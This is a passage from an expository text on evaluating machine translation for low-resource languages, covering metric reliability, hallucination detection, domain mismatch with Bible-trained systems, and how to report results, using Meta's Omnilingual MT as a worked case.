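*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by having the same people rate the same six translation systems on news and on two technical domains that were new to the metrics. The study covers three language pairs and has 18,800 ratings. In the new domains, the metrics' agreement with human ratings was as high as 0.69 on single passages. Most of this apparent robustness disappeared once the researchers allowed for disagreement among people, which limits how high a metric's agreement can go. On chemistry text, agreement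 was 0.78 to 0.83 for the metrics and 0.96 for people.

Schmidt and colleagues recommend comparing how well a metric agrees with human raters to how well the raters agree with each other. If raters agree at 0.70 in one domain and 0.95 in another, a metric that scores 0.69 in both is nearly as good as a human rater in the first and much worse in the second. They also found that different metrics tend to make the same mistakes, while human raters' errors are largely independent, so averaging several raters removes more error than averaging several metrics.

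Metrics that don't need a reference have similar problems. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) tested COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that uses only the source and the output, on commercial text such as user interfaces and technical documentation. COMETKiwi was only slightly better than guessing at telling a machine translation from a version that a person had corrected, and a metric that prompts GPT-4.1 did worse.

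One example is an exercise sentence with a blank for the reader to fill in. COMETKiwi gave 78.89 to the German translation that kept the blank and 84.20 to one that filled it with "lösen" (solve), which was not in the source. The invented word raised the score because it made the sentence complete. Further training on 10,000 to 20,000 examples derived from human corrections made COMETKiwi better at picking the corrected version, but few low-resource projects have that many corrections.

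Metrics can also be less reliable on informal text. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compares COMET with a large language model used as a judge. The two disagreed in 21 to 50 percent of cases for conversations and social media, but in only about 10 percent for more formal text such as how-to guides. Disagreement alone does not show which was wrong, but the researchers saw COMET give lower scores to better translations that were more informal, and some of the reference translations were too formal for the text.

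Language models cannot reliably replace human judges in every domain either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), which covers 70 language pairs, reports that the agreement of both models and people varies substantially with the language and the domain. The models had particular trouble noticing when a translation was in the wrong language or language variety. This is a serious weakness for languages with little text, because a translation system may produce a better-known related language instead.

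For many low-resource languages, no suitable trained metric exists. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) worked with English, Swahili, Igbo and Bambara. They found no trained metric that covered all their language pairs, even among those made for African languages, so they relied mainly on chrF++. They also reported COMET for English and Swahili, where it usually ranked the systems in the same order as chrF++.

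An evaluator can follow their example by using chrF++ for every domain and adding a trained metric if one covers the language. The evaluator can also have two people rate 100 or 200 outputs in each domain. If a metric's scores match these ratings much less closely on health advice than on scripture, the scores are a poor measure of the gap between the two.

### Detecting hallucinations by sentence similarity

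The sentence-embedding models that find near copies in training data can also find hallucinations. The evaluator embeds each source sentence and its translation, then calculates the cosine between the two vectors. The cosine should be high for a good translation and low for an unrelated one. If the translation is into English and the embedding model does not support the source language, the evaluator can compare the output with the English reference instead.

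The difficulty is deciding how low is too low. A cut-off from another study may not suit a different language or embedding model, but the evaluator can find one from deliberately mismatched pairs:

1. Shuffle the references so that each one is next to the wrong source sentence.
2. Calculate the similarity of these pairs, which shows what unrelated text looks like.
3. Do the same for the correct pairs, which shows what good translations look like.
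4. Choose a cut-off that separates the two groups as well as possible.
5. Flag every output that falls below it, and have a person read a sample of those outputs.

Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues used this idea to compare small translation models trained on the output of a larger one. They compared each output with its reference using SONAR, a multilingual embedding model from Meta. The shuffled references clustered near a cosine of zero, so a model with more outputs in that region had probably hallucinated more. In most language pairs, training on several translations of each sentence instead of one reduced the number of outputs near zero. The researchers compared the distributions without setting an exact cut-off, and did not confirm the hallucinations by hand.

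With a cut-off, an evaluator can also estimate the hallucination rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99 percent of mismatched pairs and 3 percent of correct human translations fall below it. If 12 percent of a system's outputs do, the estimated rate h satisfies

0.12 = 0.99 × h + 0.03 × (1 − h)

so h is about 9 percent. This assumes that hallucinations look like random mismatches. Many do not, because they keep a name or a topic from the source, like the Kanuri sentence about masks in Panama that became one about the Panama Papers. The estimate is then too low.

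The mismatched pairs should come from the same domain as the outputs. Two unrelated Bible verses may both mention God and Israel, so they are likely to be more similar than two unrelated news sentences. A cut-off based on news could therefore miss hallucinations in scripture.

#### How well detectors work across languages

The most useful test of such detectors is *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a set of human-labelled translations produced by a small version of NLLB in 18 translation directions. According to *OTTAWA* (2024), it has 2,865 examples, with 145 to 197 for each direction. The source text comes from FLORES and from online discussions, mostly among Wikipedia editors. Professional translators marked each translation as having no hallucination, one or two hallucinated words, a partial hallucination or a full one. In one full hallucination, the model translated a German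 fragment about checked documents as "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying."

Dale and colleagues tested each detector on pairs of sentences with different labels and measured the share it ranked correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. For hallucinations, the best detectors scored 0.89 in directions with plenty of data, such as German to English. In the low-resource directions, which involve Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, the best score was 0.79, which means about one pair in five was ranked in the wrong order.

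The choice of detector mattered more for the low-resource languages. Most detectors based on a separate model did much worse on them, probably because the models had seen too little text in those languages. One that checks whether each sentence logically implies the other did little better than chance. The exception was BLASER-QE, which builds on SONAR and was trained further on human judgements of similarity.

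The simplest detection method was also the most consistent across translation directions. It uses the log-probability that the translation model assigned to its own output, on the assumption that invented text gets a lower probability. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial services often do not provide.

Dale and colleagues chose many of HalOmi's sentences because earlier detectors had marked them as suspicious, so the benchmark can't show how often NLLB hallucinates in normal use. Its scores also combine the two kinds of text, so they don't show whether detection gets worse outside the translation model's training domain.

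#### A detector for Sinhala

HalOmi does not cover Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka, so Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) made their own Sinhala-to-English data for *Fact over Fiction*. They introduced errors into correct English translations by changing names or numbers, replacing words with their opposites, swapping subjects and objects, or having a translation model rewrite the sentence until its meaning changed. They then trained a model to read the Sinhala and English together and mark the wrong words.

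On 3,017 test sentences, about half of them damaged, the detector had an F1 score of 0.841 for individual words. F1 combines the share of marked words that were really wrong with the share of wrong words that the detector marked. The researchers also measured how often each method gave a damaged sentence a higher risk score than an undamaged one:

| Method | Correctly ranked pairs |
|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.972 |
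| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 0.882 |
| Translation model's log-probability | 0.880 |

A detector trained this way might learn to recognise odd English and ignore the Sinhala. The researchers tested this by pairing correct English translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences. The detector flagged all of these pairs, but only 4.5 percent of the same translations when paired with their own sources, so it does use the source. But a version trained on the English alone still ranked 85 percent of pairs correctly, so the artificial errors were partly recognisable without the source. Real hallucinations may be harder to recognise from the English alone, so 0.972 probably overstates how well the detector would find them.

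The researchers also ran the detector on eight systems' translations of 1,485 sentences. It flagged the fewest translations, 51, from a small NLLB model and the most, 433, from OPUS-MT, an open translation model. Nobody checked these flags by hand, so the counts don't show how often each system hallucinated. The sentences came from a cleaned web corpus built for NLLB, and NLLB may have done well partly because it had trained on some of them.

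Two kinds of false alarm were common. The detector sometimes flagged a harmless synonym, such as "said" for "stated", because its training data had labelled such changes as errors. It also flagged grammatical subjects that English requires but everyday Sinhala leaves out.

False alarms matter more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a system hallucinates in 100 of 10,000 sentences, and a detector finds 98 percent of hallucinations but wrongly flags 4.5 percent of good translations, about the rates in the Sinhala test. It would flag 98 hallucinations and about 445 good translations, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. Such a detector is useful for deciding which sentences people should read first, but the number of flags is a poor estimate of how often the system hallucinates.

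### Counting carried-over wording

Similarity methods are poor at detecting a single biblical word in an otherwise accurate sentence. "Wash your hands with holy water" means nearly the same as the correct sentence, so its similarity score would probably be high. A simpler check is to compare how often words typical of the training domain appear in the system's output and in the references.

The evaluator first needs a list of such words. One way to make it is to calculate, for every word in the output language,

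ratio = rate in the training text ÷ rate in general text

and keep the words with a high ratio, such as 20 or more. A person should remove words that are also common in the test domain. It is important to fix the list before looking at the output, because a list made from the system's mistakes would exaggerate them.

In an invented example, a system trained on the Bible translates 500 news sentences into English, and the evaluator counts words such as "scroll", "prophet" and "behold" in the output.

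| | System's output | References |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Religious terms | 60 | 4 |
| Religious terms per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Sentences with at least one | 45 | 4 |

The output contains 60 religious terms and the references contain four, a ratio of 15. The ratio is uncertain because four is a small count. If the terms occurred independently, the 95 percent interval would run from about 6 to more than 50, but even the low end is a large excess. Counting the sentences that contain religious terms guards against another error, since a system stuck in a loop could produce all 60 terms in one translation.

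News includes stories about bishops and religious festivals, and a good translation of them needs religious words. The target count should therefore not be zero, as the four terms in the references show. As with scores, running a general-purpose system on the same sentences gives a useful baseline.

The check misses a lot. It would have caught "scroll" in the Luganda sentence about the first novel, but not "in all the earth", which consists of ordinary words. It would also have missed the three grasshoppers in the Bambara sentence and the Kanuri sentence about fingers and toes. Translations can therefore be inaccurate even when the count is low. Biblical wording can also be correct in meaning, so someone should read the 45 sentences and decide which ones would mislead a reader.

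The method is hardest to use for translation into a language whose only large body of text is the Bible. There may be no general text to calculate the ratio from, so a speaker of the language has to choose the words. If words change form a lot, the program must also count by stem, or it will miss most occurrences.

### Rating adequacy and fluency separately

Human raters can find errors that every automatic check misses, but a single quality score would not separate hallucinations from other bad translations. More detailed schemes can have the same weakness. In the scheme Zouhar and colleagues used, raters labeled a translation "unintelligible" if it was either badly garbled or unrelated to the source.

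The procedure of Müller and colleagues keeps the two apart. An evaluator can adapt it as follows:

1. Draw at least 100 random sentences from each domain. Mix the system's translations with the human references and hide which is which.
2. Show the rater only the translation, and ask whether it is fluent, partly fluent or not fluent.
3. Afterwards, show the source and the translation together, and ask whether the translation is adequate, partly adequate or inadequate.
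4. For each domain, count the translations that are inadequate but at least partly fluent.
5. Compare this count with the count for the human references.

If raters judge fluency before they see the source, it can't influence that judgement. If enough people are available, it is better to use different raters for the two questions. The fluency raters then need to know only the output language.

Evaluators must combine the answers sentence by sentence, because the totals alone are not enough. In this invented example, two systems have the same totals for 100 translations:

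| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 40 | 40 |
| At least partly fluent | 70 | 70 |
| Both inadequate and at least partly fluent | 10 | 40 |

Most of system A's failures are visibly broken text, while all of system B's could mislead a reader. Separate averages for adequacy and fluency would not show this difference.

The combined count still includes some fluent translations that are wrong but related to the source. To separate these from hallucinations, Dale and colleagues ask annotators whether the source word and the wrong word belong to the same general category of meaning, whether they have some other connection in meaning, and whether there is a reasonable explanation for how one led to the other. If all three answers are no, the word is a hallucination. By this test, "holy" for "clean" is a mistranslation, because both words relate to purity. The warning not to drive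 or use machines, which a medical system produced from a Koran verse, is a hallucination except for the words "do not".

With 100 sentences per domain, a hallucination rate of 35 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A sample that size is enough to distinguish 35 percent from 2 percent, but not to detect a small improvement. Measuring rare hallucinations requires reading more translations, and a detector can reduce the work. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 2,000 translations. People read all 100 and find 40 hallucinations, then read a random 200 of the other 1,900 and find 2. At that rate, the 1,900 unflagged translations contain about 19 hallucinations, so the estimated total is 59, or 3 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 2 to 5 percent, which is wide because the estimate for the unflagged translations is based on only two hallucinations. Reading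 only the flagged translations would give no estimate of how many hallucinations the detector missed.

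## How to report results so that readers can judge them

Readers of a translation paper or product page rarely see the test sentences, so they have to judge whether the system suits their own text from a score, the number of languages and perhaps a comparison with older systems. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined the evaluations in 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020. A growing number relied only on differences in BLEU, without a significance test or human ratings, even though researchers had proposed at least 108 metrics they claimed were better. Recent papers also tended to copy scores from earlier work without confirming that the data and scores were comparable.

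Marie and colleagues proposed a guideline to prevent such faults, but a developer could avoid them all and still test only on Bible verses. Omnilingual MT, Meta's system for more than 1,600 languages, is a good case for working out what else a report needs. Alastruey and colleagues presented it on 17 March 2026, tested it widely, and gave enough detail for readers to check many of the conclusions.

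### Three test sets for 1,600 languages

The main results come from three test sets. The table counts language varieties, each a language in a particular script or dialect. The last column counts varieties with fewer than 40,000 pieces of parallel text (mostly single sentences), which is roughly the size of a Bible plus one small extra source.

| Test set | Language varieties | Domains | Varieties with little parallel text |
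|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel of John | 1,561 | 1 | 1,293 |
| FLORES+ | 213 | 3 | 34 |
| BOUQuET | 275 | 8 | 101 |

The Bible test covers by far the most languages, but 83 percent of them have little parallel text to train on besides scripture. The training data included Bible text in about 1,600 languages, so the test is in-domain for most languages.

Alastruey and colleagues give several counts of the languages the system can translate. They report "non-trivial" performance from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. They estimate that translations into English are passable for 440 languages and good for about 130. All of these figures rely mainly on the Gospel of John.

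### From Bible scores to 440 languages

The estimate of 440 comes from the following calculation:

1. The researchers translated the Gospel of John into English from the other 1,560 language varieties.
2. They scored the translations with MetricX, which compared them with an English reference.
3. They took other translations that people had rated from 1 to 5, and fitted a curve that predicts the rating from the MetricX score.
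4. They used this curve to estimate an average human rating for each language in the Bible test.
5. They counted the languages with an estimated average above 2.5.

OMT-LLaMA, the project's large language model, passed for 440 languages. OMT-NLLB, its encoder-decoder model, passed for 416, and Meta's older NLLB for 221.

#### The Gospel of John

The researchers chose a Gospel because the Gospels exist in the most languages, and they chose John because it differs most from the other Gospels. Even so, about 30 percent of John's verses closely resemble verses in other books. For example, "If you will ask anything in my name, I will do it" has a close parallel in Matthew.

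Overlap on this scale could decide whether a language passes. Suppose translations average 3.2 on the similar verses and 2.3 on the rest. The overall average is 0.3 × 3.2 + 0.7 × 2.3 = 2.57, which is above the threshold, although the system fails on the verses that are new to it. Separate scores for the two groups would show whether this had happened.

Alastruey and colleagues also acknowledge contamination, since models have probably trained on the entire Bible. This matters most for translation into English, because English versions of the Gospel of John are widely available online. A model that recognises a verse from a name or two might complete it from memory without understanding the rest of the source. Contamination affects comparisons between systems less than it affects absolute claims, such as how many languages a system understands, because all of the models have probably seen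 the English text.

#### MetricX and the curve

The researchers chose MetricX partly because it shares no components with their own models. However, half of the reward in the last stage of OMT-LLaMA's training came from MetricX, so the model had learned to score well on the metric later used to evaluate it. The effect was probably small. On Bible text translated into English, that stage raised the score on xCOMET, another trained metric, only from 0.685 to 0.689. OMT-NLLB did not go through this stage and still passed for almost twice as many languages as NLLB.

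The curve is a weaker step. It relies on human ratings of translations of BOUQuET, which contains no scripture. Only 43 of the 161 rated translation directions involved English, and about half of those were into English, so the researchers fitted the curve on 21 or 22 source languages and applied it to 1,560. For translation from lower-resource into high-resource languages, MetricX scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.55 with human ratings of single sentences.

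Averaging over a whole Gospel removes much of the random error in a metric such as MetricX, but not a bias that affects every verse. If MetricX scores biblical English too high, the estimates for all the languages are too high.

A noisy metric also pulls estimates towards the average rating of the translations used to fit the curve. Suppose every translation deserves a rating of either 4 or 1, and the metric classifies 80 percent of each kind correctly. If two thirds of the rated translations are good, their average rating is 3.0, the same as in Meta's rated data. The curve then predicts 3.67 for translations with a high metric score and 2.0 for those with a low one.

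Now suppose that only 40 percent of the translations from another language are good. Their true average is 2.2, but 44 percent get a high metric score, so the predicted average is

0.44 × 3.67 + 0.56 × 2.0 = 2.73

This language would pass the threshold of 2.5 when it should fail. The example exaggerates how crude the metric is, but the metric still overstates quality for any language whose translations are worse than the rated sample.

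#### The threshold

A rating of 2 means that important information is missing or wrong, as when "Flight to London" becomes "Flight from London". A rating of 3 means that only unimportant details may differ. Alastruey and colleagues say that an average of 2.5 roughly means the system conveys the core meaning of most sentences. But a system with that average could still produce many translations that are unrelated to the source.

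The apparent doubling since NLLB depends on this threshold. At a stricter threshold of 3.5, all three models passed for about 130 languages. The new models therefore produced passable translations for many more languages, but hardly changed the number with good translations.

In their abstract, the researchers describe the models as "close to solving the 'understanding' part of the puzzle" for the languages tested. In the results section, they write more cautiously that the models remain far from solving translation for less common languages. The numbers support the more cautious claim, since 440 is only 28 percent of 1,560.

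### The same models on other text

BOUQuET covers fewer languages but has eight kinds of text, including conversation, instructions, stories and social media posts. The table gives chrF++ scores for translation into English, grouped by how much parallel text each source language has. NLLB here is the version with 3 billion parameters.

| Pieces of parallel text | OMT-LLaMA | OMT-NLLB | Gemma 3 | NLLB |
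|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 65.1 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 61.5 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 56.1 | 51.3 | 52.4 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 37.4 | 34.8 | 32.1 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Under 1,000 | 21.6 | 23.2 | 24.6 | 22.7 |

On the Bible test, OMT-LLaMA beat every competing model for 1,045 languages, about two thirds of the total. Most languages in that test have between 1,000 and 40,000 pieces of parallel text. For this group, OMT-LLaMA leads Gemma 3 by only 0.2 points on both BOUQuET and FLORES+, probably because it learned many of these languages largely from scripture, which helps most with translating other scripture.

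However, the groups contain different languages in each test, so this does not measure a domain gap. A proper comparison would use the same languages in both tests, and there are enough of them. The three test sets cover 1,714 varieties in total and the Bible test covers 1,561, so the Bible test lacks at most 153 of BOUQuET's 275 varieties, and at least 122 are in both.

OMT-LLaMA has a clearer lead in the same group when translating from English, with 18.8 on BOUQuET against 14.8 for Gemma 3. Both scores are low. A result from Nyalang and Debbarma gives a rough idea of the bottom of the scale. Before they fine-tuned NLLB, it scored 11.89 on chrF, a similar metric, and only 0.50 on BLEU when translating English into Kokborok.

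The main BOUQuET results combine all eight domains, which can hide large differences between them. An appendix gives scores for each domain from smaller experiments on five African languages. For one fine-tuned version of NLLB, the scores in one translation direction ranged from 28.57 on reflective writing to 38.55 on conversation. The column labels for the two directions seem to be swapped, judging by the overall scores elsewhere in the paper.

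#### Human ratings

Human ratings give better evidence that Omnilingual MT works outside scripture. In 57 directions, three raters scored each translation of BOUQuET text by the best version of Omnilingual MT and by the best competing model. Omnilingual MT averaged 3.38 and the competitors 2.67, and it did better in 44 of the 57 directions. The gap was largest for translation from higher-resource into lower-resource languages, where Omnilingual MT averaged 2.99 and the competitors 1.61.

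These ratings do little to confirm the figure of 440, because only one of the 57 directions involved English. The threshold for "passable" in the Bible calculation may also be too low. An average of 2.67 would have met it, yet the researchers describe the rise from 2.67 to 3.38 as a jump from "useless" to "useful" for many directions.

The averages also exclude several directions that the researchers cancelled after over 80 percent of the first batch had received the lowest rating. They disclose this in a footnote but do not say how many directions they dropped. If there were five and Omnilingual MT had averaged 1.2 on them, its overall average would fall from 3.38 to 3.20.

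A small human evaluation could test the 440 languages directly. The researchers could draw 20 at random and have people rate English translations of 100 everyday sentences from each. That is 2,000 translations, compared with nearly 98,000 in the ratings just described, where two systems each translated 854 sentences in every direction. If 15 of the 20 passed, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 51 to 91 percent, or about 224 to 402 of the 440. Finding raters would be the hard part, since many speakers of small languages know Spanish, French or Indonesian better than English.

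Alastruey and colleagues are open about many of these limits. They warn that the Bible covers a narrow domain in old, formal language, and that a model trained to write it would sound unnatural and make mistakes. They say they cannot tell how many languages have good enough translations from English, because no automatic metric measures fluency well in the smallest languages. They also name translation directions in which every system failed, such as Spanish into Tzotzil. But these limits are hard for readers to find because they are spread over a very long paper, while the language counts are in the abstract.

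### What a report should contain

A useful report puts the following information close to the main result:

- the sources of the training text and how much came from each
- the translation direction, the version of the system, and the prompt and metric settings
- a score for each domain, with the number of test sentences and a confidence interval
- the gap between the training domain and each other domain, in points and as a percentage
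- the domain with the worst result
- the hallucination rate in each domain, and how raters defined a hallucination
- how many test sentences overlap with the training data, and the score without them
- any languages or documents that the evaluators dropped, and why
- the languages, directions and uses that they did not test

The training sources come first because readers need them to tell which tests are in-domain. Alastruey and colleagues admit that their account of the training data is incomplete, but say that sharing the model makes up for this. Sharing it would help, because outsiders could then run their own tests. But in *Meta's Omnilingual MT for 1,600 Languages*, an online discussion from the week of the announcement, a commenter writing as one of the researchers said they had been unable to release the model's weights. The weights may have been released since.

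In the invented example below, developers trained a system on 31,000 Bible verses and 2,000 dictionary sentences to translate from English into language X. The brackets contain 95 percent intervals. The baseline is a general-purpose system that translated the same sentences.

| Test text | BLEU | Baseline BLEU | Adequacy out of 100 | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture (500 sentences) | 35.0 (33.2–36.8) | 21.0 | 74.0 (72.2–75.8) | 1.0% (0.4–2.3%) |
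| Schoolbooks (300 sentences) | 14.0 (12.3–15.7) | 20.0 | 50.0 (47.2–52.8) | 8.0% (5.4–11.6%) |
| Health leaflets (300 sentences) | 9.0 (7.6–10.4) | 19.0 | 41.0 (38.2–43.8) | 15.0% (11.4–19.5%) |
| News | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

A few lines under the table can supply the rest:

- Worst domain: health leaflets. Adequacy is 33 points lower than on scripture (interval 29.7 to 36.3), a drop of 45 percent.
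- Overlap: 40 scripture sentences closely match training verses. Without them, BLEU on scripture is 33.1.
- Not tested: news, conversation, the northern dialect, and translation from X into English.

The gap is measured in adequacy points because BLEU scores are hard to compare across domains. The baseline's scores of 19 to 21 suggest that the health leaflets are not much harder to translate than the scripture.

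Readers can estimate the quality they will get by weighting the adequacy column by how much of each kind of text they translate. The "Not tested" row shows that someone who mainly translates news can't do this. The table is short enough for an abstract page, a product page or a model card, the summary of training, tests and intended uses that developers often publish with a model.

### Two ways to word the same result

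Many readers will see only one sentence about a system. The developers in the example could write either of these:

- "The system translates language X at 35 BLEU."
- "The system scores 35 BLEU from English into X on held-out scripture; untested on news."

If developers report a score without naming the kind of text they tested, a reader would naturally take it as a statement about the whole language, including news and health advice. Naming the text limits the claim to what the developers measured. If they have also tested health leaflets and the system scored 9, they should report that too, because leaving out a known bad result is more misleading than not having tested at all.

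The qualification belongs in the same sentence as the number, because others will repeat the number. Slator's *Meta Targets 1,600 Languages in AI Translation* gives the language count in its headline, and its first sentence says that Omnilingual MT extends "support" to over 1,600 languages. The article later distinguishes coverage on paper from reliable translation, but a headline has no room for that distinction. "Support" could mean that the training data included the language, that the output was better than random, or that people could use the translations.

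A more exact version of Meta's claim might be: "On the Gospel of John, we estimate from an automatic metric that translations into English are passable for 440 of 1,560 language varieties." This is still an impressive result, and readers can see which text it applies to and that it is an estimate.

Researchers can report separate scores and still draw too broad a conclusion from them. Nyalang and Debbarma published results for general text and the Bible side by side, and cautioned that their comparison with earlier Bible-only systems was not strictly controlled. But they wrote that their scores showed "reasonable cross-domain generalisation", although they had trained on both kinds of text. To show generalisation, they would have needed to test on a domain absent from the training data.

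### When a Bible score is the right score

A Bible test is the right test for some users. A team drafting a new Bible translation wants to know how good the drafts of the remaining books will be, and a news test would be little help. The team should still check which verses were tested and in which direction. The eBible experiments showed that a held-out book is a better guide than random verses, but a Gospel may be a poor guide to the poetry and law of the Old Testament. The estimate of 440 languages does not apply to such a team, because it is for translation into English and the team translates into the local language.

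Scores on narrow benchmarks are also worth reporting because they can be the only evidence available for a language. Meta's three test sets cover 1,714 varieties. FLORES+ and BOUQuET together cover at most 488 of these, even if they have none in common, so at least 1,226 are only in the Bible test. If researchers refused to publish Bible scores, speakers of these languages would have no evidence about whether the system works, and developers couldn't tell whether a new version was better than the last.

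A low Bible score can be especially informative, because a system that has learned a language almost entirely from scripture and still translates scripture badly will very probably do worse on news. Meta's results therefore give good reason not to rely on the models for most of the 1,120 languages that failed. This does not apply to a system trained on plenty of other text, which may do better on general text than on the Bible, as happened with translation from Kokborok into English.

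These are good arguments for publishing Bible scores, but not for presenting them as a measure of general translation quality. A system can score high on scripture and still translate news very poorly, as the results for African languages and Cherokee showed. Someone choosing a system for a clinic needs to know that nobody has tested it on health advice, especially if no better test is available.

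Even a long checklist should add little work for a small project that can barely produce one test set, because most of the items describe work the project has already done, and it can write "not tested" for the rest. For example, a project whose only text is the Bible can still report its training text, the book it held out for testing, the overlap it found between the two, and the uses it has not tested.
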